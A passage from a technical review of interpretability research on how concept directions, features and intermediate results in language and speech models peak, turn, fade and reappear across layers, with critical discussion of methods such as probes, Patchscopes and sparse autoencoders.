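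Other properties barely fade. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), linear probes distinguished texts in five languages with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the embedding, in all six models tested. Nonlinear probes improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

### Counting peaks for one concept at a time

The most direct study of multiple peaks is Henry's work on "concept allocation zones", the stretches of layers around each peak in a concept's separation curve. In the second version of the paper, from August 2026, he retracts or corrects several claims he made in the first, from May.

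Henry studied 35 models (29 base and six instruction-tuned) from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts. Henry then calculated the separation measure S at the last token of each text in every layer. S is the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes.

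The procedure for finding peaks has three steps:

1. Find the local maxima of S that are at least two layers apart.
2. Keep those with a prominence of at least 0.5% of the curve's highest value. Prominence is the height of a peak above the higher of the two valleys beside it.
3. Draw a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks, and merge two regions if the valley between them is too shallow (less than 3% of the highest peak).

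Suppose S takes the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 over five layers. The peaks are 0.6 and 0.8, with a valley of 0.5 between them. The first peak has a prominence of 0.1, which is 12.5% of the highest value, so both peaks count and the curve has two regions. The regions cover the whole network, and every curve has at least one region.

Henry found an average of 2.20 regions per concept-model pair. *Geometric Evolution Maps* gives the full distribution for 17 concepts in the 29 base models. Of these 493 pairs, 113 have one region, 225 have two, 108 have three and 47 have four or more. By this measure, 77% of the curves dip and recover at least once.

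#### Causation in OPT-2.7B

The curve for causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model, has three peaks. Henry gives each peak a score,

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}},$$

where C is the share of the activations' total variance that lies along their main direction at the peak, the bars denote averages over all layers, width is the number of layers in the region, and N is the number of layers in the model. A peak scores highly if it stands out clearly, if one direction accounts for much of the variance, and if its region is wide.

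Solving the formula for prominence gives an estimate of how far each peak stands out. The deeper of the network's two valleys is at about 25% of depth, near layer 8, which gives rough widths for the regions. If C is close to its average at every peak, the middle factor is 2, and the scores imply the prominences in the last column.

| Peak | Depth | Score | Approximate width | Estimated prominence |
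|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3% | 0.04 | 3 layers | 7% of average S |
| Layer 4 | 12% | 0.87 | 6 layers | 100% of average S |
| Layer 23 | 72% | 0.30 | 24 layers | 17% of average S |

S has a small peak at layer 1 as it rises to its main peak at layer 4. It then falls until about layer 8 and rises to a broad peak at layer 23. That second rise may be larger than 17% of average S, because prominence is measured from the higher of the two low points beside a peak, and for the last region one of these is near the end of the network.

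Curves for the same concept differ between models, and so do curves for different concepts in the same model. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, causation has a single peak at layer 25. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12, while sentiment has one main peak at layer 10. The curves for the Qwen 2.5 models have deep valleys (26 to 36%), but the extra peaks in Gemma 2 have prominences below 10%. Across 26 models, Henry found almost no correlation (0.11) between model size and how often the curves have several peaks, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

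### How reliable the extra peaks are

The number of peaks depends heavily on the prominence threshold. With a minimum prominence of 10%, Henry finds one region for each of the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL. Lowering the minimum to 0.5% adds three more, for credibility, negation and temporal order.

The number of regions also depends on the data. The first version of the paper reported an average of 3.4 regions, which fell to 2.20 when Henry rebuilt the data with a full 250 pairs per concept. A second peak for causation in GPT-2 XL, near layer 13, also disappeared.

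Some shallow valleys could be noise. If a share f of the variance within the classes lies along the line between their averages, and each class has n independent texts, the sampling error in that distance gives S a standard error of about

$$\mathrm{SE}(S)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n}}.$$

With f = 0.1 and n = 250, this is 0.028. The strongest of the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL reaches an S of 1.17, so for a typical concept the standard error would be 3% of S or more, about as large as the shallowest valley the procedure keeps. Every layer processes the same texts, so the errors partly cancel in comparisons between layers. The deep valleys in Qwen 2.5 are very unlikely to be noise, but the average of 2.20 regions probably includes some peaks that are noise. Henry reports that a check of the weakest peaks against shuffled data covered only five of 28 models, though ablation tests on all 28 suggest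 most of these peaks are more than noise.

#### A valley that a probe might not see

Even a statistically solid valley in S may not mean that the concept has become harder to read, because S also falls when unrelated variance grows. The causation curve shows signs of this. C, the share of variance along the main direction, is highest near the valley at 25% of depth, and Henry notes that a high C with a low S points to a dominant direction that doesn't distinguish the classes.

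A linear probe could ignore such a direction and might show no dip. Fitting probes at layers 4, 8 and 23 would be a simple test. If their accuracy also fell at layer 8 and recovered by layer 23, the dip would be much more convincing.

#### The texts and the token

Another weakness is that one language model wrote all the contrasting texts, so they reflect how that model portrays each concept. On four models, Henry compared the results with those from newer texts written by 14 models. The depth of a concept's peak shifted by a median of 9.4 percentage points, or about three layers in a 32-layer network.

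Human raters found problems with the newer set too. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that 31 people rated 180 of its pairs and 66% of the pairs passed. For 14 of the 17 concepts, at least 76% of ratings were favourable, but causation and deception reached only about 63%, and none of the ten pairs for moral valence passed. Many of the negative examples for these three concepts express the concept's opposite rather than its absence. A text about something morally bad still has a moral valence, so a curve based on such pairs measures the difference between good and bad.

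Henry measured S only at the last token and did not systematically test other positions. A valley could therefore mean that attention has moved the information elsewhere, or that the last token's vector temporarily encodes something else.

Henry, an independent researcher, carried out the whole project alone and designed the peak detector partly on the data it was later used to analyse. Henry acknowledges this and reports that the study confirmed none of its seven predictions, including one about a common order of concepts across models. The results of Rizwan and colleagues give some independent support for dips in the middle layers, but they concern token identity and benchmark tasks rather than these seven concepts.

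### Different directions at different peaks

When a concept has a shallow peak and a deep one, its direction differs between them. Henry compared the two directions in 34 concept-model pairs, with as few as four models for one concept. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, which correspond to angles of 83 and 66 degrees. Random directions in these models would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the directions at the two peaks are related but far from identical.

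This difference matters a lot for a probe that stays fixed across layers. If two bell-shaped classes lie four standard deviations apart at both peaks, a probe fitted at the shallow peak would be 98% accurate there. At the deep peak, its accuracy would fall to about 79% if the cosine between the two peaks' directions is 0.41, and to 59% if it is 0.12.

#### Words first, meaning later?

There may be two peaks because the first reflects individual words and the second reflects meaning built up from context. For credibility, the shallow direction might respond to words such as "reliable" and "dubious", and the deep one to whether the whole passage sounds believable. Henry therefore predicted that shallow directions would be more similar than deep ones to the embeddings of concept-related words.

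The prediction failed. The cosine with those embeddings was about 0.02 at both peaks, no higher than chance, and did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.82).

This rules out the literal version of the idea, in which the shallow direction points towards the embeddings of particular words. It is weaker evidence against the general idea, because a few layers of processing could turn a word-based direction away from the original embeddings. A better test would use texts that express the concept without its usual words and check at which peak they can still be separated from texts without the concept. Rizwan and colleagues ran a similar test for meaning in general, using paraphrases. Later layers distinguished paraphrases from distractors more reliably, but errors caused by shared words persisted throughout the network. These results fit a gradual shift in emphasis from words to meaning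 better than a clean division between shallow layers that represent words and deep layers that represent meaning.

#### The withdrawn claim of an abrupt transition

Henry leaves open whether the peaks reflect two separate features or a single direction that turns gradually. In the first version of the paper, Henry described the change between peaks as an abrupt transition between two ways of encoding a concept. In some models, the cosine between neighbouring layers drops near the valley, to as low as 0.35. Henry withdrew the claim in the second version, after a check showed that sharp turns coincided with valleys no more reliably than in shuffled data.

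The low cosines between peaks don't settle whether the peaks are separate encodings, because directions change about as much within a single region. The average cosine between the start and end of a region is 0.285, which is within the range Henry found between peaks. To show that two peaks are separate encodings, a study would have to find that their directions differ more than those of equally distant layers on a curve with one peak.

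### How fast directions turn

*Geometric Evolution Maps* measures the turn between neighbouring layers as

$$\omega(\ell)=1-\lvert u_\ell\cdot u_{\ell-1}\rvert,$$

where $u_\ell$ is the concept direction at layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a complete reversal also counts as no change. The average rate is 0.295 per layer, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.70, or an angle of 45 degrees.

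Concept directions turned in every model. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a region ranged from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. In 15.4% of concept-model pairs it was below 0.1, meaning the two directions were almost at right angles. Directions generally turned faster per layer in shallower models, with rates ranging from 0.586 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, to 0.118 in Gemma-2-9B.

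Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. To estimate it, Henry split the text pairs in half, calculated a direction from each half at the same layer and compared the two. The cosine between them averaged 0.970 across seven models. However, this check used the layer where the concept is most distinct, and the directions at the start of a region are probably noisier. In Gemma-2-2B the cosine was only 0.760, so some of the apparent change in direction in that model is estimation error.

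The cosine between the start and end of a region also depends on where the boundaries are. Wider regions give directions more room to turn, and the correlation between a region's width and this cosine is −0.53. The largest turn in a single layer averages 0.380 and has almost no correlation with width (−0.07), so it is a better basis for comparing models.

The direction keeps turning at the end of a region. For the 598 regions that end before the network's last layer, the average cosine between the direction at the region's final layer and the direction at the next layer is 0.828, an angle of 34 degrees. Including the other 493 regions would raise the average to 0.906, but only because they end at the last layer, whose direction is then compared with itself.

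### Why directions turn

A concept's direction can turn just because the network's whole coordinate system turns with depth. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine 12-layer language models that differed only in random seed and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each pair of neighbouring layers, he fitted a single rotation to about 250,000 token vectors, without using information about concepts. He then applied this rotation to the earlier layer's concept directions to predict those in the later layer.

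Rotating the earlier directions accounted for 93% of the variation in the later ones, compared with 76% without rotation. The average turn was 29 degrees per layer. Because the same rotation works for all the concepts, their directions keep roughly the same angles to each other as they turn.

This turning need not serve any special purpose. Suppose a layer adds to each vector h an output that is approximately Ah, where A is a matrix. The result is (I + A)h, and I + A can be broken down into a stretch and a rotation. In two dimensions, if the layer adds a vector at right angles to h and 0.55 times as long, the sum points 29 degrees away from h. If A were symmetric, and not so large as to reverse any direction, the layer would only stretch the space. Oskin found that A was almost as asymmetric as a random matrix. By his measure, 67.5 to 68.7% of A's squared size was in the part that makes it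 asymmetric, compared with 70.6% for a random matrix. A layer would therefore need an unusual structure to avoid turning its inputs.

If every layer turned a concept by 29 degrees in a new direction, its cosine with the original would be 0.51 after five layers and 0.26 after ten. That is already within the range Henry found between shallow and deep peaks, so small turns could add up to such a difference without two separate encodings.

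*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 28 to 34 layers. It compares several ways of constructing a direction that makes a model more or less willing to take risks. Most of these directions changed greatly with depth, though one based on personas kept a cosine similarity with itself of about 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. The relationships between directions at the same layer stayed much the same across depth, so averaging a direction over many layers before comparing it with another can hide a relationship that exists at every layer.

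How fast the directions turn is less certain than whether they turn. Oskin's 29 degrees between neighbouring layers corresponds to a cosine of 0.87, whereas *Geometric Evolution Maps* gives a rate equivalent to 0.41 for the smallest GPT-2, which is the same size as Oskin's models. Oskin fits one rotation to a large sample of tokens, while Henry compares class averages at the last token, where changes specific to a concept or a position can add to the shared rotation. Rotation doesn't change S, so the turning can't explain the dips in S at any speed.

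### Early features that return at the output

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found an apparent return of a different kind. They trained sparse autoencoders on individual layers of Pythia-12B and also applied each one to the other layers. Their inputs were 26,074 exam questions, each followed by its possible answers, and they read the activations at the last token.

Features from the autoencoders trained on layers 0 and 2 were highly active in the early layers. Their activity fell sharply in the middle layers and partly recovered towards the output. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around those layers, and features from layer 30 stayed active across the upper layers.

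The pattern varied by school subject. Features related to history and business faded after the third block and returned sharply in the last one. For philosophy, a weak signal of 3 to 4% lasted until about block 11, then faded and later returned. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that early and late layers may both represent details of individual tokens, while the layers in between do more abstract processing.

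#### What a fixed dictionary can show

An autoencoder trained on layer 2 looks for the same directions at every layer where it is applied. If its features stop activating at layer 15, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to directions that the autoencoder doesn't cover. Their later activity shows that the network's activations have become more like those at layer 2 again, not that the network lost the knowledge of history and then recovered it. The autoencoders from layers 10 and 15 support this reading, since they also stopped working well on layers far from their own.

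The autoencoder's design could exaggerate the inactivity in the middle layers, because it keeps only the strongest of its 512 entries for each text. If all activations in those layers share a large component, the same entry could be the strongest for almost every text, and the others would be inactive even if the concepts they represent were still present. Subtracting each layer's average activation before applying the autoencoder would test this.

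The subject labels are also rough. A language model used ten texts that activated each feature to name it, and Sawmya and colleagues checked the name on five texts that activated the feature and five that didn't. A feature could pass with one false positive. They matched features to subjects by the similarity of their names, which made "Paper-related Chemistry" the closest match for chemistry. Only 211 of the 512 entries in the dictionary they used to choose these settings were ever active during training.

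Early features can also carry only limited information about a school subject. At layer 0, the last token has had little chance to gather information from the rest of the question, so a feature that seems to detect history there may mostly be responding to the token at the end of the last answer. If so, when such features return, they would be bringing back token-level information. This is plausible because Rizwan and colleagues found that, in other models, token identity became easier to read again in later layers, even with a new probe at each layer. Fitting new probes at each layer of Pythia-12B for both the subject and the final token would show which of the two returns.

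### Groups that form without labels

Clustering shows another pattern, in which structure weakens with depth and doesn't return. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of similar activations in nine models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. At each layer they took 100,000 tokens from ordinary text, scaled their vectors to the same length and compressed them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, then found dense groups of at least 50 tokens and marked the rest as noise. Neither algorithm assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction.

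The share of tokens that belonged to any group fell from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones, and the groups became less clearly separated. Massive activations probably didn't cause these changes, because all vectors had the same length. The compression to 50 dimensions probably didn't either, because it distorted distances less in later layers than in early ones.

A language model labelled each group as syntactic, semantic or mixed. Syntactic groups remained common through the first half of Llama 3.1 8B and the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B, after which mixed groups became more frequent. In the later layers, more groups reflected the next token as well as the current one.

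A layer can have fewer clusters without having fewer readable concepts. Early layers may form tight groups because many tokens are the same word or have the same grammatical role. As context makes each occurrence more distinctive, these groups can spread out, even if a linear probe can still identify the properties their members share. Specht and colleagues also used the same minimum group size at every layer, so a concept that split into several groups of 40 tokens would disappear from their count.

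Specht and colleagues found a decline, whereas Nalagatla and colleagues found a U-shaped discovery curve. Specht and colleagues measured how many tokens of running text belonged to a group, while Nalagatla and colleagues counted groups among isolated tokens. Running both methods on the same tokens would show whether the recovery in the U-shaped curve depends on the missing context or on the counting method.

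## Intermediate results that a network computes, uses and drops

A concept can also fade because the network no longer needs it. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital. Once later layers have computed Austin, keeping Texas readable doesn't help the model. Training scores only the final prediction, so it doesn't favor preserving a value after the last component that needs it has read it.

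If this is right, a depth curve for "Texas" should rise in the layers that identify the state and fall after the layers that use it. A probe can test whether this intermediate result appears and disappears, but only an intervention can show that the model used it in between.

### A two-step question, token by token

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed questions it could answer with part of the wording missing. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, it may be linking the song directly to her without going through John Lennon. From the remaining questions, they sampled ones where the model got both the first step and the full question right, which left 379 for LLaMA 3 8B.

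The researchers read the middle entity with Patchscopes, a method that takes the activation vector at one token and inserts it into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector encoded him. This is a lenient test, because they tried every layer as the insertion point and counted a success if any of three generated texts named the entity.

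In the Dallas question, the two positions to read would be "Dallas", where the first step ends, and "is", where the model has to produce the answer. The table gives averages for LLaMA 3 8B, a 32-layer model, on questions it answered correctly.

| Event | Position | Cases detected | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle entity (Texas) readable | "Dallas" | 46% | 8.9 |
| Information passes to the last token | "Dallas" to "is" | 78% | 10.2 |
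| Answer (Austin) readable | "is" | 74% | 13.5 |
| Middle entity readable | "is" | 37% | 14.3 |
| MLP output favours the predicted token | "is" | 18% | 27.8 |

The first three rows follow the order expected of a two-step computation, in which early layers identify the state at "Dallas", attention carries something from there to "is", and the answer appears at "is" a few layers later. The fourth row fits less well because the middle entity becomes readable at the last token slightly after the answer does. But each average covers only the cases where the reader succeeded, so the rows describe different sets of questions and can't establish the order within any single question.

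These figures are for the first layer at which an entity is readable, so they don't show when it fades. A map of all the successful readings in LLaMA 2 13B shows that, at the end of the first step, the middle entity was readable mainly from two groups of layers, one early and one late. Readings from the late group worked almost only when Biran and colleagues inserted the vector after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. The entity therefore seems to change form rather than disappear for good, and someone using only one of the two reading methods would have seen a single rise and fall.

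### Interventions on the middle entity

The most direct evidence that a model uses the middle entity comes from replacing it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of sparse features, and traced which features influenced the answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found using a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

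Suppressing the features for "Dallas" weakened those for "Texas" but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged, which suggests that the model handles the two parts of the question separately. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model doesn't rely only on Texas to reach its answer. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are ones where it worked. The method is also poorly suited to finding the layer where Texas disappears, because one feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of many later layers.

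Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons, which do belong to particular layers. They traced 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. Numbering the layers from 0 to 31, they found these groups:

- Dallas and other places in Texas: layers 0 and 5
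- Texas: layers 6 and 21
- naming a capital: layers 17, 21 and 23
- saying "Austin": layers 30 and 31

Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single capital-naming neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This result counts against the idea that the model drops the middle entity as soon as it has used it. If the model can still answer "Texas" after a change at layer 23, the last eight layers must still have access to the state.

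Replacing a value at successive layers also shows when it stops affecting the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does this for chains of two to six lookups among made-up entities, with the facts given in the prompt so that the model can't rely on memory. The experiments patch activations from a run with one altered fact into a run with the original facts. In Qwen3-4B, the effect on the answer is largest in early and middle layers and disappears by layer 20 of 36. In Qwen3-1.7B, it disappears by layers 12 to 16 of 28. Later layers no longer use the patched positions, although a probe might still read the entity there.

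A model may also fail because an intermediate result appears too late. Biran and colleagues collected questions that combined two facts, where a model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. In four of their six models, the middle entity became readable later on these questions than on the ones answered correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, it became readable at layer 11.9 on average, compared with layer 8.9 for correct answers. They suspected that the entity was appearing after the layers that could have looked up the next fact, so they took the vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position and reran the layers that followed. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

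Those rates are upper limits, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to try. Still, the result fits the idea that an intermediate value is useful only to particular layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) supports the same division of roles between layers for simple factual questions. In every language model tested, the early layers at the entity's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the last token had the most influence on the answer.

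### Longer chains, where the answer can come first

The orderly sequence may partly result from studying two-step questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable in earlier layers as the number of steps increased.

| Steps in the question | First middle entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
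|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

With four steps, the answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the first middle entity, on average. A model that worked through the chain one step at a time couldn't produce that order. GPT-J-6B, the other model in the study, doesn't show this reversal. With four steps, its first middle entity becomes readable at layer 5.4 on average, and the answer at layer 9.5.

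Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers retrieve many related facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that deeper attention layers select among them. An early reading may also be closer to a guess than a result. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment, whereas Liu and colleagues required only that the model answer the full question and each of its steps correctly. The answers to some of Liu and colleagues' longer questions could therefore be easy to guess from the last few words. Patchscopes is also noisy in shallow layers, but the reversal in Llama 3 remained after each of two methods of filtering out suspect readings.

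So a middle entity's depth curve doesn't have to peak before the answer's. If the model recalls the two in parallel, the middle entity's curve could rise and fall without the entity contributing to the answer.

### How a layer can erase what an earlier one wrote

Erasing something from the residual stream means adding its negative. Suppose the stream h contains a value along a direction φ of length 1. The amount present is φ · h, so a later component can clear it by writing −(φ · h)φ:

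$$h' = h-(\varphi\cdot h)\,\varphi .$$

If the amount of φ is 3, the component adds −3φ and changes nothing at right angles to φ. Without the rescaling before each layer, two neurons that output zero for negative inputs can do this. One reads φ and writes −φ, which removes positive amounts, and the other reads −φ and writes φ, which removes negative amounts. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer's feedforward layer can clear a stored unit vector this way even with the rescaling. Together with a parallel layer that stores a new value in the same place, the feedforward layer can overwrite the old value.

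The proof shows only that a transformer can erase a value. The best direct evidence that trained models do so comes from a small language model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) follows what one attention head in layer 0 writes to the stream. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently write in the opposite direction, after which only 12% of the layer 0 head's output remains along its original direction.

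To test whether the layer 2 heads were responding to the first head, the study removed that head's output from the values they copy. The remaining share then rose to 0.91, and the opposing writes almost vanished. About 85% of the erasure in layer 2 therefore depended on reading what the first head had written. This is strong evidence of active removal, but only for one head's output. It doesn't show that networks also actively remove a labelled concept such as "Texas".

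#### Cancellation without a target

Larger models show a weaker kind of cancellation that is easy to mistake for erasure. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, the two additions partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and layers further apart don't cancel on average.

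The paper finds that an MLP opposes the previous layer's addition less than it opposes an addition taken from another token. If the MLP were rejecting what the previous layer wrote, it should oppose that addition more. The opposition seems to come from the shape of the neurons' gates. In these models, a gate multiplies each neuron's signal by a function such as SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)), which is slightly negative when the gate is closed (about −0.27 at g = −1). A neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open therefore weakens it slightly when the gate is closed, and 62% to 83% of gates are closed at any given token.

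The next MLP cancels 15% to 46% of a direction's size on average, but it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions. Any value may lose some strength this way, whether or not later layers still use it. A negative cosine between two layers' outputs is therefore poor evidence that the second layer is removing a result that the network has finished using.

#### Values that nobody removes

A value can also shrink relative to the rest of the residual stream without changing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several language models. If it grew by 5% per layer, the relative size of a value that no layer renewed would fall to 38% of its original level after 20 layers. A refitted linear probe can correct for the change in scale, so its accuracy should fall only if unrelated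 variation along the same direction also grows.

Some networks leave values in place after using them. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies small two-layer transformers that sort numbers. The researchers deleted the first attention layer's output from the stream right after the first MLP read it. Any information relevant to the decision that this output carried directly to later layers was already in the MLP's output. In most of the transformers, the MLP's output was also redundant by the final readout, but in at least five the readout still depended on it.

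In the normal run, no one deletes the attention output, so a probe could still read it after the network has finished using it. A value can therefore stay readable to the last layer, with no drop in its depth curve, even if the network stopped using it long before.

### A reasoning score that falls and recovers

Gemma-2-2B's reasoning score dips between layers 6 and 14. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit and colleagues suggest that combining several facts takes deeper processing, which temporarily pushes the model's activations towards simple factual recall. The dip may therefore not mean that an intermediate result disappears for a while, though it looks that way at first.

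Their positive examples were 5,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts, and their negative examples were 5,000 single-fact questions from TriviaQA. They subtracted the average last-token activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. According to their appendix, they did this separately at every layer, so the direction is a refitted reader. The curve shows the average score of the positive examples along that direction, minus the average score at layer 0.

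A refitted direction undermines the explanation. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the two class averages at layer ℓ, m the point halfway between them, and w the direction from μ⁻ to μ⁺, scaled to length 1. The score of the positive average is then

$$w\cdot\mu^{+}=w\cdot m+\tfrac12\lVert\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\rVert .$$

The second term can't be negative, so the positive examples used to fit the direction always score higher on average than the negative ones, even in the middle of the dip. The first term depends on the midpoint between the two classes. If it drops from 0 to −10 while the distance between the classes doubles from 4 to 8, the positive examples' average score falls from 2 to −6. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that reasoning questions have started to resemble recall questions.

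At layer 15, for example, where the score recovers, the probe is 87.6% accurate on held-out questions, yet its raw score is negative on every test prompt in the ablation experiment, averaging −21.44. The probe classifies by comparing each score with the midpoint between the classes, not with zero, so a negative score can still fall on the reasoning side. Palit and colleagues, however, interpret the negative scores as the absence of a reasoning signal.

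It is unclear which direction they plotted. The main text writes it with a bar, which usually means an average, but doesn't define the bar. If they averaged the direction over layers, the curve uses the same direction to read the concept at every layer, and the dip could come from a change in the concept's own direction. The curve doesn't support the claim about factual recall whether or not they averaged. A fall in held-out accuracy or in the distance between the classes over layers 6 to 14 would be better evidence that the concept had become harder to read.

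It is also unclear how much of the concept is reasoning, because the probe may partly be detecting how a question is phrased. One feature that contributes to the probe's score responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", and it appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and none of the recall prompts. There is no evidence that the model used this value to answer, since removing the features specific to the probe didn't change the next token.

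### A position curve that is clearest where it matters less

To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how far along the line it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and ran them through Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At several layers, they averaged the activations for each character position and plotted these averages along the three directions in which the averages varied most.

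In the early layers, the positions form a line that bunches up towards the end, which makes many of them hard to tell apart. At layers 18 and 22, they form a smooth spiral. By layer 26, the spiral has dissipated, according to the figure's caption.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the subspace containing the position information has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, long before the spiral is clear. Removing position-sensitive neurons in the layers where the spiral is clear reduces the accuracy of line-break predictions only slightly. These interventions suggest that the spiral is not a clear example of a value that the network computes, uses and then drops.

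An early change may have a larger effect partly because it has more layers to spread through. Changing the count at layer 3 affects everything the model later computes from it, but by layer 20 the model has already finished some of those computations. The network may also be able to use the early representation even though it looks cramped in a three-dimensional plot.

The disappearance at layer 26 is uncertain too. The main text describes the curve there as having extra grooves, perhaps from finer-grained components, which would mean position is still present in a more complicated form. The text also refers to the residual stream, while the caption refers to MLP neurons. If the plot shows neurons, the MLP at layer 26 may respond less to position while the stream still carries position information from earlier layers. Fitting a probe for character position to the stream at layers 22 and 26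 would show whether position had become harder to read, and patching the position information at the same layers would show whether the model's output still depended on it.

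## Speech models: sounds, words and speakers across depth

Many speech models learn by filling in hidden stretches of a recording, so their last layers must provide the information needed to predict the training target. If the target is close to the raw sound, acoustic detail that faded in the middle layers can become readable again near the output. The evidence that the training target causes this late recovery is good for speech sounds and more mixed for speaker identity.

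### Learning from unlabelled speech

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM share a design. A convolutional network turns the waveform into one vector per 20 milliseconds, and a stack of transformer layers (usually 12 or 24) combines these vectors with information from the rest of the recording. In training, the model receives a recording with some frames masked and has to pick the right label for each masked frame from a set of candidates. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, write the loss for one frame as

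$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,e_{c'})/\tau)},$$

where x is the model's output for the frame, $e_c$ is the vector for the correct label, sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and C is the set of candidates.

The models differ in where the labels come from. wav2vec 2.0 learns a set of codes for the convolutional network's output as it trains, and it has to pick the correct code for a masked frame from a set that also includes codes sampled from other masked frames of the same recording. HuBERT uses k-means clusters that stay fixed during training, and in the first round these are clusters of MFCCs, a standard summary of the short-term sound spectrum. A new model is then trained from scratch to predict clusters of the first model's layer 6 activations. WavLM also predicts clusters of activations from HuBERT's intermediate layers,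 but its input has added noise or overlapping speech. So wav2vec 2.0's targets are close to the sound, while the targets for WavLM and for HuBERT after its first round are based on sound that another network has already processed.

### The dip in phone information

The double peak that Pasad and colleagues found in 2021 appeared in only one of the three versions of wav2vec 2.0 they tested. Large-60k, with 24 layers and 60,000 hours of training speech, had phone peaks at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19, with a dip at layers 13 to 17. Base, with 12 layers and 960 hours, peaked once, around layers 6 and 7. Large-960 combined the larger network with the smaller dataset and did not have the dip. Pasad and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to the amount of training data, not the size of the network, though they had only one trained network of each kind.

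Words are easiest to decode from the layers where the phone score dips. That score is the mutual information between k-means clusters and phone labels. The researchers computed the same score for 500 words, using 5,000 clusters. In Large-60k, the word score was about equally high from layer 12 to layer 18. To measure meaning, they compared the activations with GloVe vectors, which represent words by the contexts they appear in. The comparison used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear projections of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. The correlation with GloVe was highest at layers 14 to 16, and layer 15 also had the best average result on 11 tests against human judgments of word similarity.

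Pasad and colleagues explain the dip in two steps. In the middle layers, each frame's vector holds more information about the surrounding speech and less about the sound at that moment, some of which may have moved to other positions. In the later layers, the vectors become more like the input again, because the model has to distinguish the masked sound from the alternatives. CCA supports the second step, since similarity to the convolutional network's output falls through the early and middle layers and then rises again, as it would in an autoencoder that compresses an input and rebuilds it.

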